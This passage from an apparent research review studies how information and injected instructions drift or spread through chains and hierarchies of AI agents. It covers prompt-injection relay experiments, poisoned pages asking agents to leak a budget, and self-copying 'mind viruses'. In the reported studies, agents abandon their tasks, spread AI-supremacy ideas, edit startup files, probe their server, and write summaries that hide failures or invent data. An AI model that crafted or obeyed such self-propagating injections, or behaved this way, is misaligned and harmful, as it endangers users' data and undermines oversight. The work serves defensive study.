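Bayesian listeners would behave exactly this way if their prior gave A a 75 percent probability and each message arrived correctly about 91 percent of the time.

After ten hops, the orchestrator can infer almost nothing from the wording about whether the reader named a source, though it can still infer a good deal after two hops, the depth of the purchasing system. The theorem describes where long chains end up, but most agent hierarchies are short, so the speed of the drift matters at least as much as where it ends. If agents copied more carefully, keeping A 99 percent of the time and turning B into A only 3 percent of the time, long chains would still end with a 75 percent chance of holding A. But a chain that started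 from B would have only a 6 percent chance of holding A after two hops, and it would take about 17 hops to get halfway to 75 percent.

In this model, each chain keeps switching between the two versions, and at any late point a quarter of the chains hold B. With thousands of possible messages instead of two, chains could all follow the same prior and still have little in common at any one moment. This may partly explain why Moussaïd and colleagues saw their chains grow apart while the overall tone shifted in one direction.

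The result also depends on how listeners choose their words. A listener who always picked the most probable word would say "pear" every time, so the chain would exaggerate the prior instead of matching it. The result also depends on nobody checking with the first speaker.

### Early chains of language models

Acerbi and Stubbersfield ran transmission chain experiments with language models in *Large Language Models Show Human-Like Content Biases in Transmission Chain Experiments* (2023). They found that chains of models favored some of the same content as chains of people, including gender stereotypes, negative information, and information about threats and social life.

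Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, measured attractors directly. They ran 20 human-written texts, such as scientific abstracts, through chains of 50 model calls, with five repeats for each text. Every model in a chain received the same instruction to rephrase the text, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. The researchers scored the results for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

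For each property they fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

final = I + s × initial

The attractor is strongest when the slope s is 0, because every chain then ends at the same value wherever it began, while at a slope of 1 the initial differences persist in full. The attractor is at I/(1 − s), the value that the line leaves unchanged. In the two-version example, s would be 0.6 after one hop and about 0.13 after four.

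Attractors were stronger with open-ended instructions than with the instruction to rephrase, and stronger for toxicity than for length. The texts at the end of a chain also often differed as a group from those after a single step, so testing a model on one summary may not reveal how text will change over a chain of summaries. The models were from 2024 or earlier, and the numbers for current models may well differ.

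Perez and colleagues did not call attractors priors, because it is unclear whether language models have priors in the sense that people do. People in Bartlett's experiments had to work from memory, whereas a model has the whole text in its context window and can reproduce it word for word. How much a model changes a text therefore depends heavily on what its developer asks it to do and on how it selects words.

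### Translation chains, temperature and tighter prompts

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested both factors. A model translated each English document into another language and back, and repeated the round trip 100 times. The documents were 100 to 200 words long and included 150 each of news articles, book summaries and film scripts. To measure factual accuracy, a separate model split each text into small claims and checked them against the original.

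Results depended strongly on the intermediate language. French, German and Dutch did relatively little damage, and Thai did the most. For news articles, accuracy fell roughly five times as fast through Thai as through French. One Thai chain began with a news item about a lorry driver who was fined after a load of slabs fell off at a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth round trip, a bus had received a $50,000 fine because of a large rock. By the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock that caused an explosion. Each version reads as a plausible news item, and a reader who saw only the last one could not tell that the story had changed.

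Adding languages lowered accuracy further. When each round trip passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German in random order, the accuracy score fell to about 5 percent within ten round trips. Mixing models had less consistent effects. With Thai as the intermediate language, a chain that alternated between a stronger and a weaker model did better than the weaker model alone but worse than the stronger one.

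Mohamed and colleagues then varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word, while repeatedly translating 30 news articles into French and back. At a temperature of 1, accuracy kept falling throughout the chain. At a temperature close to 0, it dropped slightly in the first two round trips and then stayed level. This makes sense because a model with almost no randomness gives nearly the same output each time it gets the same input. Once a text comes back from a round trip unchanged, it will probably come back unchanged from all later ones, with any errors from the first two trips still in it.

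The team also compared three versions of the prompt. The simplest only asked for a translation, while the strictest listed guidelines, including one to preserve the entire original meaning. Stricter prompts preserved more of the content. Rephrasing in English also led to steady losses, even though the prompt asked the models to keep the full meaning. The experiments used small models of seven to nine billion parameters, so the absolute losses are probably larger than a current frontier model would produce, especially in Thai.

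### A hundred hops between agents

Of these experiments, the one in *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) most closely resembles reports between agents. At each hop, a fresh instance of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash received a text, was told it came from an AI agent, and had to share the important parts with the next instance. The researchers ran 100 chains of 100 hops for each starting text.

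The first of five studies used a 195-word news article, written for the experiment, about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. The researchers tracked 26 facts and details in it. On average, 8.8 of them, or 34 percent, remained after 100 hops. Most of the loss came in the first 20 hops, after which chains stabilized at around nine items and 50 words.

| Kind of content | Share left after 100 hops | Hops until half was gone |
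|---|---|---|
| Place, organization, sum of money, quantities | 50% or more | More than 100 |
| Dates, vote count, people's names | 25–50% | 7 to 57 |
| Percentages, claims, hedges, quotations, durations | Under 25% | 1 to 3 |

Content in the last row matters most for real hierarchies because it disappears within the two or three hops that a report may travel. In the article, a councilman argued that the budget was likely to increase. Hedges and claims like these had a half-life of one hop. A statement can survive after losing the words that marked it as a guess or as one person's opinion.

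At the end of each chain, the researchers asked a model to present the text to a human reader. The number of surviving items barely changed, from 8.7 to 8.8. This is expected from the data-processing inequality, since the last model had no access to the original article.

A second study followed ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight. The texts made much the same points, but their stated confidence ranged from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". Their assertiveness scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, started between 2.4 and 7.2, and after 100 hops all ten averaged close to 4.4. A trace of the original order remained, but it was too small for someone who received only the last message to tell whether the first author had been guessing or certain.

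In another study, the chains started from four arguments about a policy, two stronger and two weaker. When all four were in the same text, the stronger ones kept 25 percent of their content on average and the weaker ones 14 percent. When each argument was retold alone, strength made little difference. An argument for denser housing on environmental grounds kept 34 percent of its content alone but only 14 percent alongside the others. The political direction of an argument had almost no effect. Team leads usually condense several reports into one, so a finding that would have survived in its own report may be lost when it is combined with more striking ones.

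Retelling also made descriptive text sound more like advice. In a balanced passage about how organizations handle personal data, directive expressions such as "ensure" or "prioritize" rose from 1.1 to 3.1 per 100 words. On average, fewer than one of the passage's three original perspectives survived. The text still took no strong position, and no one had injected an instruction. A supervising agent that detects injections by searching for commands might therefore flag ordinary reports that have been retold many times.

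Retelling by models affected alarm differently than retelling by people had. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five versions of a post about a career change, each with a different emotion. After 100 hops, a model serving as judge still classified 96 percent of the anxious posts as anxious and 94 percent of the angry ones as angry, although their tone had become less negative. It classified only 4 percent of the disgusted posts as disgusted. In the last step, a model rewrote the text for a human reader, and the share of anxious posts that still read as anxious fell from 96 to 27 percent. Most of the rest now read as hopeful. If agents treat warnings in the same way, an alarm could pass through every layer of a hierarchy and lose its force in the final report to the user. But a post about a new job is very different from a safety warning, and nobody has shown that the result applies to warnings.

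The researchers also showed original and relayed texts to people, about 200 for each of the five kinds of content. Readers of the original library article answered 81 percent of factual questions correctly, compared with 42 percent for readers of the relayed version. Most readers of the relayed version could still give the share of residents who supported the plan, but only 1 percent could identify the councilman who had voted against it.

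People nevertheless found the relayed sweetener texts more credible. On a seven-point scale, credibility rose from 3.8 to 4.4 for a hedged text and from 3.4 to 4.3 for an assertive one. Trust also rose. This may be partly because the chains moderated the exaggerated tone of both originals. The result does not extend to every kind of text. Readers of the relayed library article considered it less informative than readers of the original did, and readers of the relayed policy arguments found them much less balanced. A later section considers whether the loss of sources has a similar effect on AI agents.

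### The wording of the instruction

Some of this may be due to the instructions rather than the models. Ghafouri and Ferrara told each agent to share the important parts, which meant leaving other parts out, so a model that cut the article to 50 words was arguably following its instructions.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) raises this objection against much of the research on simulated societies of language models. One of its six standards for such simulations is that prompts should not steer agents towards the result. In a review of 576 studies, AI models used as judges found steering in about half of the prompts. The paper then repeats five published experiments, including a telephone game with 15 agents in which the original researchers had told each agent to pass the message on as accurately as possible.

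The replication ran the game with the instruction to be accurate, without it, and with an instruction to be as inaccurate as possible. It measured how similar in meaning each message was to the first. Without the accuracy instruction, similarity fell significantly faster. The paper concludes that the high fidelity in the original experiment came from the prompt and was not a natural property of the agents.

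It also reports no significant difference between agents given no instruction about accuracy and agents told to be inaccurate. But the estimated difference was about four times as large as the one between the first two conditions, though much less precise, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.079). The experiment therefore cannot show that ordinary retelling is as bad as deliberate distortion.

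The objection is strongest against claims about people. If a simulation is meant to show how rumors spread in human society, telling the agents to be accurate spoils it. *The PIMMUR Principles* explicitly exempts research on how groups of machines behave in their own right. In an agent hierarchy, the instruction is part of the system being studied, because a developer or a parent agent has to write one. The paper also criticizes telephone experiments because their agents often have no memory and merely rephrase what they receive. Such agents are poor models of people but fairly good models of subagents that start with a fresh context.

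The replication suggests that language models do not distort what they relay at a single fixed rate. This agrees with Mohamed and colleagues, who preserved more with stricter prompts, and Perez and colleagues, who found weaker attractors when the task was more constrained. A request for accuracy is easy to add, and a team lead that has one will probably lose less than the agents in the library experiment did. None of the experiments suggests that such a request prevents all loss.

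### Content near and far from a model's defaults

Together, the experiments support the limited generalization that content very different from what a model would write by default tends to fade or move towards that default. Examples are emphatic confidence, strong emotion, minority arguments and careful attributions. Content close to the default, such as a moderate tone and the main names and sums in a story, is fairly stable.

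This tendency affects content whether it is true or false. Suppose one reader in the purchasing system correctly reports a price in Canadian dollars. If the agents above it usually write about US dollars, the correct currency could be lost at each retelling. If the reader had wrongly reported US dollars, later agents would have no reason to change the error. Similarly, in the lorry driver's story, pounds had become dollars by the tenth round trip and were still dollars at the hundredth.

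The poisoned page's invented failure rate could also survive retelling, because it is short and answers the buyer's main question, just as the level of public support was central to the library story. The chains most quickly remove wording that would help the orchestrator doubt the figure, such as "according to the maker's website". A demand in capital letters to email the budget at once would probably lose its urgency. It is less clear whether the request itself would survive, because none of the chains carried an instruction for its agents to follow.

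Real hierarchies differ from these chains in ways that could preserve more or less of a message. They usually have only two or three layers, so content with a half-life of 50 hops is unlikely to be lost. Their agents also know what question they are trying to answer, which should help them keep relevant details but may make them drop everything else sooner. A team lead also merges several reports at once, and only the experiments with competing content resemble that.

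The largest gap is that none of the chains had an adversary. The researchers chose or wrote the starting texts to study how they would change, and nobody revised a text after seeing which parts survived, as an attacker can. Judging by the results of these experiments, an attacker might begin by using a moderate tone, putting the false claim where the main point of the story would be, and leaving out anything that a summary would cut. The average result for a library article is weak evidence of how a text revised in this way would fare, or a text built specifically to make agents copy it.

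## Where injected instructions are lost or passed on in summaries

None of the retelling chains carried an instruction. Suppose now that the ninth reader in the purchasing system opens the page with the hidden request to email the buyer's budget, and that only the orchestrator can send email. The budget leaves the company only if the request gets through four stages:

1. Seen: the reader opens the page, so the request enters its context.
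2. Written: the reader's report to its lead contains the request in a form that an agent could still follow.
3. Read: the next agent takes that report into its own context.
4. Acted on: an agent with access to the budget and to email does what the request says.

Writing and reading happen twice here, since the lead has to put the request into its own report before the orchestrator can see it.

### What a single success rate hides

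Most tests of prompt injection report only an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the system does what the attacker wanted. A rate of zero might mean that the reading agent never opened the page containing the injected request, that its report left the request out, or that the orchestrator read the request and did not obey it.

The difference matters when someone changes the system. For example, an attack might succeed 9 percent of the time in each of two systems where readers report directly to an orchestrator. Both systems might then gain a layer of team leads that include the request in their summaries as often as the readers do.

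| | Agents that write the request down | Orchestrators that obey it | Success without team leads | Success with team leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 10% | 9% | 8.1% |
| System B | 10% | 90% | 9% | 0.9% |

Depth protects System B but barely helps System A. If the company instead keeps the flat design and installs an orchestrator that obeys injected instructions half the time, the attack's success rate rises to 45 percent in System A and falls to 5 percent in System B. The original 9 percent rate is not enough to predict either result.

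### Following a marked instruction

*Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) counted the stages separately. Each injected instruction contained a unique string, called a canary token, and software searched every tool call for it. The 950 runs, conducted in March and April 2026, covered five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek Chat v3, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 764 used text, including 256 without any attack for comparison. The other 186 used mainly PDF files.

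In the test closest to a hierarchy, one agent opened a poisoned web page and wrote a summary to a shared memory. Another agent read the summary and emailed a report. Wang counted the attack as successful if the token appeared in an outgoing message.

| Model | Runs | Saw the instruction | Wrote it into the summary | Next agent read it | Token went out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
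| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every model saw the instruction in every run, so the differences between them arose entirely when they wrote the summary. In all 19 runs where the instruction entered the shared memory, the attack succeeded in sending out the token. A compromised agent usually finished its assigned task too, so a purchasing manager would still receive a recommendation and might notice nothing wrong.

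The middle column gives the relay rate, which is a rough estimate when samples are small. The result of zero in 40 for the two Claude models is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8 percent. For GPT-5-mini, the 95 percent confidence interval is 5 to 36 percent. In the purchasing system, the request has to get into two summaries to reach the orchestrator, so it would succeed once in 400 attempts at a relay rate of 5 percent and about once in eight at 36 percent.

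The results also depended on how the instruction arrived. DeepSeek's overall attack success rate was 25 percent across four tests, but its rate in each test was close to 0 or 100 percent. DeepSeek followed the instruction in 0 of 24 runs, spread over 17 days, when it was in a note already in memory, and in 8 of 8 when it arrived in the result of a tool call. The attack also succeeded in 8 of 8 runs of the web-page relay, but in only 1 of 28 runs of a test in which the agent first had to raise its own permissions. A different mix of these tests could have produced an overall rate anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

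Wang suggests that DeepSeek trusts live tool results more than stored notes. This is hard to reconcile with the relay test, in which the second agent also read the instruction from memory and the token was still sent every time. A summary that another agent had just written may have looked different from a note planted in advance, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

The PDF runs had only three trials per condition. Both Claude models again kept the instruction out of every summary, and DeepSeek again passed it all the way through. GPT-4o-mini wrote it into every summary, but the next agent acted on it in none of the three runs where the text was visible in the PDF and in one of the three where it was invisible to human readers. GPT-5-mini never opened the PDF, so its attack success rate of zero is not evidence that it resisted the instruction.

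Wang also tried four defenses, and their results varied by channel. A keyword filter on everything agents wrote to memory stopped all 12 PDF attacks against DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini but none of the web-page relays on those models. Wang attributes this failure to instructions that were in memory before the filter started working. That explanation fits the planted notes but not the relays.

These are small experiments on one kind of task, summarizing a document and emailing the result, and the injected instructions were undisguised. Wang ran the models at a temperature of zero, so repeated runs of a test are nearly identical and the confidence intervals are probably too narrow. The software checked only for the exact token, so a summary that reworded the request without it would count as clean. A model that drops odd strings for ordinary reasons would also look like one that resists attacks.

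Newer models from the same makers have since superseded all five. The closest tests on newer models use one model at a time, so they show how a model that reads an injected instruction writes its summary, but not what the next agent does with that summary.

### The case for summaries as filters

Wang's results for the Claude models fit an argument that summarizing protects a hierarchy. A summary keeps what the parent agent asked for, and a request to email a budget is irrelevant to a pump's quality. If the agent reading the page does mention the request, it will probably describe it ("the page asks AI systems to send an email") rather than repeat it as a command. A capable model may also recognize the attack and leave it out on purpose. On this view, every summary is another filter, so relay rates are low and depth makes a system safer. Wang therefore recommends placing a model that filters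 well wherever one agent writes for another.

Any one of these effects can stop an injected instruction, so an attack gets through only when relevance, rewording and recognition all fail to stop it. These failures are not independent, because an instruction that looks like part of the task is relevant, hard to recognize as an attack, and easy to restate as an ordinary finding.

### Irrelevant instructions and relevant ones

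Summaries seem to drop most irrelevant instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) took 100 different injections from real websites and gave the pages to 13 models to summarize, each in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or less than 2 percent. Models whose developers keep the weights private followed it in 5 of 800 runs and pointed it out in 201. In about 70 percent of runs they did neither and simply summarized the page. The researchers did not count how often such summaries kept some trace of the instruction, but most appear to have left it out without mentioning it.

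Results differ when the attacker wants something that resembles a good answer. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, compared unrelated instructions, such as promoting a product, with instructions to introduce an error into an otherwise normal response. In their example, a workshop announcement is correct except for the starting time. They tested models that were available in September 2026 and told each one that the document was untrusted. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded on one set of summarization tasks.

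| Model | Unrelated instruction | Instruction to introduce an error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.3% | 6.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.3% | 15.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.3% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6.7% | 25.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.8% | 28.0% |

Meta-SecAlign did worst on the instructions to introduce errors, although its developers trained it specifically to resist prompt injection. With three different instructions per document, at least one succeeded for 17 to 54 percent of documents, depending on the model. On a set of news summaries, the rates were lower for most models. Five of the seven had rates between 1 and 8 percent per attempt, but DeepSeek's was 55 percent.

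Gong and colleagues wrote the instructions using a model that knew the user's request and a correct answer, both of which a real attacker may have to guess. Human reviewers also judged that about 9 percent of the intended errors in language tasks were not errors. But the researchers did not adapt the instructions to a particular model or keep rewording them until they worked. The models ran with little or no reasoning, and more reasoning might have helped them.

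An injected instruction of this kind can do harm even if the reader agent's summary omits it. Once the reader has obeyed the instruction and reported a wrong failure rate, the summary can pass that rate up the hierarchy as an ordinary false claim. A canary token test would then indicate that the summary had removed the attack, even though the false claim remained. The team lead would have no instruction to detect or refuse.

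A higher-level agent can act on the request to email the budget only if the summary passes it on, so summaries should protect better against harmful actions by higher-level agents than against false reports. But a request for action can look like part of the job. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) put injections into the files and program output that agents met during 40 software and file-management tasks. GPT-5 followed the injections in 26 percent of runs, often treating them as necessary steps in the work. It completed the user's task in 94 percent of attacked runs.

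### Commands, descriptions and new commands

Wang's PDF runs weakly support the idea that rewording weakens an instruction. GPT-4o-mini, as the second agent, acted on the visible PDF instruction in all three runs where DeepSeek had written the summary, but in none of the three where another GPT-4o-mini agent had written it. Wang suggests that DeepSeek copied the instruction word for word while GPT-4o-mini paraphrased it, but calls this mechanism unconfirmed. Three runs of each are too few to settle the matter.

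Nguyen and colleagues tested rewording more directly, by paraphrasing text before the agent read it. They used 20 attacks and a group of tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. Averaged over five models, the attack success rate fell from 58 to 42 percent, though it rose slightly for two, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B. Paraphrasing preserves the meaning of an injected instruction, including the action it calls for. Explicitly telling the agents not to follow instructions in what they read worked much better, cutting the average to 14 percent.

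Rewording an injected command as a description may not make it safer. When *ClawSafety* (2026) compared three otherwise similar cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6's defenses responded to text phrased as a command but not to text phrased as a statement. If that holds more widely, an agent that reads a page and describes its instructions could remove the command phrasing that would have alerted the next agent.

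Summaries can also turn ordinary facts into instructions. The growth of directive language in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains was one sign of this. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) looked for this effect in compaction, where an agent running out of context replaces its history with a summary and continues from that. The tests involved no attacker, and each task had a record of which actions the user allowed, so Chu could check every permission or prohibition in the summary against it.

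Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote restrictions that the record did not support in 1.2 and 2.4 percent of summaries, and unsupported approvals in 0.1 and 1.3 percent. In the clearest cases, the summary included an approval but left out its later withdrawal. Chu restarted the agent from such summaries and compared the results when neutral text replaced the false approval. The replacement cut unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in 48 runs in a later set. When the agent had its full history instead of a summary, it took no unauthorized actions in the first set and four in the second.

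Chu pooled the results for the first set only after seeing them, and nearly all the false approvals came from gpt-oss-20b, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Larger models may also behave differently. But Chu cites OpenAI's reports of a related problem in its own training runs. OpenAI flagged 2.15 percent of one model's compaction summaries and 0.27 percent of another's because they contained instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. An attacker might therefore be able to produce a false approval with a page that only mentions a withdrawn or conditional one, if the summarizer leaves out the withdrawal or condition.

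### Recognizing an attack

Models rarely report finding an injection. When summarizing real web pages, proprietary models did so in 25 percent of runs and small open models in 5 percent. In six runs, a model pointed out the malicious instruction but still followed it. Nguyen and colleagues tested 19 models, and none explicitly refused in more than 1 percent of runs.

If a reader leaves an instruction out of its summary without mentioning it, the budget is protected as well as if the reader had reported it. But the team lead does not learn that the ninth maker's page contained text meant to manipulate its readers, so it has no reason to doubt the failure rate that came from the same page.

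A model used only to remove injected instructions can do this much better than an ordinary summarizer, at least against simple attacks. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, gave a second model the user's task and had it rewrite each tool result without any injected content. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office tasks, this reduced the attack success rate against an agent running GPT-4o from 58 percent to zero. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack from 83 percent to 74 percent.

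Bhagwatkar and colleagues considered the benchmark's attacks weak and tried stronger ones on part of it, including some adapted to the defense. This time, 30 percent succeeded against the defense, which rewrites the whole result, compared with 75.5 percent against another that detects and deletes suspicious passages. Rewriting was clearly better, but a company could not ignore a 30 percent success rate if attackers tried often enough.

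Stricter filtering can also remove useful information, because legitimate pages contain instructions too. A pump maker might post a notice telling owners to stop using a faulty model, which the purchasing manager needs to know. An attack fails whether a model processes instruction-like text as information or ignores it, so *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) distinguishes the two. When such text appeared plainly, the tested models processed it 82 percent of the time and ignored it 11 percent. When it came with language urging the model to disregard its context, they processed it 47 percent of the time and ignored it 28 percent. A model could also ignore a badly worded safety notice.

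Whether an agent recognizes an injected instruction may also depend on its position in the hierarchy. In Wang's trials with mixed pairs of models, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the instruction out of every summary it wrote. But when it read a GPT-4o-mini summary that contained the instruction, it followed the instruction in two of three runs. The confidence interval is 21 to 94 percent, so this result only justifies a larger experiment.

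There is stronger evidence that the resistance of single agents does not carry over to a system of agents. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov's *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) showed that attackers could hijack several multi-agent systems even when the individual agents resisted prompt injection, because the subagents' reports made outside requests look trustworthy. Naik, Culligan and colleagues' *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) showed that a single injection in data that one subagent read could spread to the orchestrator and a second subagent. Four of the five models tested were vulnerable to at least one version of the attack.

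The format of a report may contribute to this. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, models followed 3.9 percent of injections when they received a page as plain text, but 1.1 percent when they received a snapshot that preserved the page's structure. The structure can reveal that a passage is hidden from human visitors. The ninth reader might have that clue when it opens the maker's page, but its team lead receives only the report's text.

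## Messages that get themselves copied

In the experiments so far, an injected instruction moved up a hierarchy only if the agents that summarized it happened to keep it. An attacker can also ask them to keep it. In the purchasing system, the poisoned page might contain a request for the buyer's budget and an instruction for every agent that reads the text to pass it on in full. Each agent that accepts this instruction, from the first reader upward, has a reason to include the text in its report.

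Self-propagating content leads the agents that accept it to pass it on. An ordinary injection can succeed through a single agent and travels further only as a by-product of the agents' normal work. Self-propagating content depends on one recipient after another transmitting it, but each tries to do so, and an agent that fails once may try again or contact a different agent. Losses at each hop therefore need not accumulate.

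As with content spreading down a tree, the expected number of agents carrying the message grows with every hop if each one passes it on to more than one new carrier on average. In a strict hierarchy, the tree determines how many agents each agent can contact, whereas agents that can message anyone have no such limit.

Researchers built early examples in 2024. As McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu recount in *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), Lee and Tiwari showed that malicious instructions could pass from agent to agent in their messages, which they called prompt infection. Cohen and colleagues built Morris II, a self-copying prompt that spread through AI email assistants. (The phrase "AI worm" also has a second meaning, malicious software that uses AI as it spreads between computers, which is the subject of Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*.)

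More recent tests suggest that the problem persists. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes an internal platform where more than 100 agents acted for different people. A tester sent one agent a message, framed as a game, that asked for private data and told the agent to forward the message to another agent. The message reached all six agents in the test group, returned to the first, and circulated for over twelve minutes, until the agents hit limits on how many actions they could take. Each agent forwarded the message to only one other, so it could circulate that long only because nearly every agent complied, though this was a single message in a small group.

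OpenAI has also found self-copying injections, using GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack its other models. According to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026), simulated agents copied the injections into their own emails and files, and OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations. OpenAI already uses GPT-Red's attacks in training the models it releases, and it plans to train future models against this kind of self-reproduction.

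### Six agents on a coding project

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and its fellows program, provides the most detailed measurements. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that spreads because the agents that adopt it transmit it. In much of the earlier work, shared storage copied the content automatically, whereas in this study one agent had to persuade another through ordinary messages.

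To develop their viruses, the researchers had a language model write variants of a text, measured how well each one spread, and had the model revise the best ones over several generations. The results therefore describe texts selected for how well they spread, and a patient attacker would also use such texts.

In the first experiment, six agents shared a coding project. One had the virus in its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before anything else, and could only send messages. The other five had coding tasks, shared files and a private memory file each. After each of the five had taken 30 turns, the software warned them that it was about to erase their context and gave them a last chance to write to memory. An agent counted as infected only if its memory file contained a clear argument for the idea.

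Two of the ideas, protecting whales and taking AI welfare seriously, were fairly harmless. The harmful ones were world dominance by a particular country and the supremacy of AI over humans. When the infected agent could message all the others directly, the AI supremacy idea spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The AI welfare idea spread among agents running each of these models except DeepSeek, whose agents did not record it in memory.

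Some infected teams stopped doing their assigned work. In the AI supremacy trials with Gemini 3 Flash, agents often edited startup files so the text would reappear later. In one of 20 trials, an agent also probed the cloud server it was supposedly running on.

In a second arrangement, the infected agent could message only one teammate, which could message the other four. Far fewer agents adopted the ideas because the virus usually failed to spread from that teammate to the others, though in some trials it did.

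This drop is good news for hierarchies, but it has at least two explanations. Retelling may have weakened the message. The researchers had also selected the texts for how well they spread from an agent with direct access to everyone, so the texts had not needed to spread across a second hop. In the direct arrangement, much of the spread came from the first agent, which kept messaging the others throughout the session. A single persistent agent can spread an idea to a whole team this way even if no other agent passes it on.

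### Ten hops with the conversation erased

The second experiment removed that persistent first agent. Two agents, each with its own files, met for a session of ten turns each. One of each agent's files held its standing instructions, which the agent could edit and the software loaded into the system prompt at the start of every session. After the session, the software erased the conversation, and any infected agent met new, uninfected agents. To spread further, a virus had to get into an agent's files and then lead that agent, with no memory of the earlier conversation, to pass it on.

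At each hop, the researchers ran the same number of meetings and divided them among the agents infected at the previous hop. An infection rate of 50 percent at the eighth hop therefore means that half the agents that met a carrier at that hop became carriers, not that half of all chains last eight hops.

For the ideological viruses, Papadopoulos and colleagues measured infection separately from the ideology expressed in an agent's answers. They counted an agent as infected if its files contained something it would probably pass on, even if the original idea had disappeared. They then asked the agent questions designed to bring out the ideology, and a model scored the answers from 0 to 2.

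Some texts that the researchers had bred again for this setting spread for ten hops with their ideology mostly intact. In others, the ideology faded but the infection rate held up. A text about American dominance ended as remarks about the agents' dependence on Linux computers. One about AI rights became a general practice of treating the next agent as real and writing down that it had existed. A third, about AI supremacy, became a plan to keep things running until humans set some goals. Three ideological texts from the coding experiment also lasted ten hops without being adapted to this setting, although their ideology scores were low and tended to fall.

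Self-propagating content can lose fidelity to the original while its transmissibility, the chance that a carrier infects the next agent, stays level. An attacker who wants a specific action gains little from a text that has turned into something mild. But a supervisor who checks only for the original goal might conclude that the hierarchy had filtered the text out, while agents were still spending time copying an altered version.

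The drift had two main causes. Agents merged the virus with their default standing instructions, which emphasize being helpful. They also restated it in their own words, which often moved it towards a version that agents accept more readily, much like the drift towards attractors in chains of retelling.

The researchers also tested viruses that call for a concrete action, from creating a file that advertises a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files. Their infection rate dropped slightly at the second hop, again mostly because agents merged the text with their default instructions. After that it stayed roughly constant.

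### Why exact copies do not drift

The viruses that lasted best included a request that agents copy at least part of the text word for word. The breeding process repeatedly produced such requests, for ideologies as well as actions.

Exact copying works because the tenth agent reads the same text as the first. If the agents are similar, the text is about as persuasive to the tenth as to the first.

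If a copying error drops the request to pass a message on, that copy will probably go no further, so most copies still in circulation include the request. Ordinary reports lack this safeguard, since a claim can spread just as well after losing its source.

Some errors survive, however, and a few help a virus spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran the four action viruses for 20 hops, deleting everything between sessions except the standing instructions. All four reached the end. Two stayed mostly unchanged because altered versions soon died out, while the other two accumulated changes. When tested on new agents, some of the surviving versions infected more than the original had. The setup forced every virus to travel through one file, so the results are weak evidence of how quickly this might happen elsewhere.

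Exact copying also requires an output long enough to hold the whole message. An agent in an open conversation can paste in a long text, but a team lead that condenses three reports into one would have to make an obvious exception to include that text in full.

### What raised and lowered infection rates

Where an agent stored an action virus made a large difference:

| Where the carrier stored the text | Share of carriers | Next agent infected | Carrier failed to pass it on | Next agent did not take it up |
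|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Most of the gap comes from carriers that failed to pass the text on. An agent with the virus in its system prompt reads it at startup, whereas an agent with the virus in another file may never open the file or may ignore it. Among the carriers that did pass the text on, about 71 percent succeeded when it was in their system prompt and 55 percent when it was elsewhere.

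Many subagents start with a fresh context and cannot edit their own role descriptions, so they should be poor carriers of a virus. But if a subagent can edit a project instruction file that the software gives to every new subagent, a virus could reach all of them in one hop.

Susceptibility also varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action viruses. Even when the researchers put a virus in its standing instructions, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, though less so when its standing instructions were blank. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, so capability alone is a poor predictor of resistance. GPT-5.4 had also rejected the harmful idea of AI supremacy in the coding experiment, but that evidently did not stop it from copying instructions that looked useful.

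Harmful content generally spread less well than harmless content. No harmful ideology spread between Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in the chain. A virus designed to leak secrets failed completely on Haiku but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash. However, Haiku passed on a virus that deleted a user's files, because the text presented the deletion as helpful. As with ordinary injections, resistance seems to depend on whether the agent recognizes the harm.

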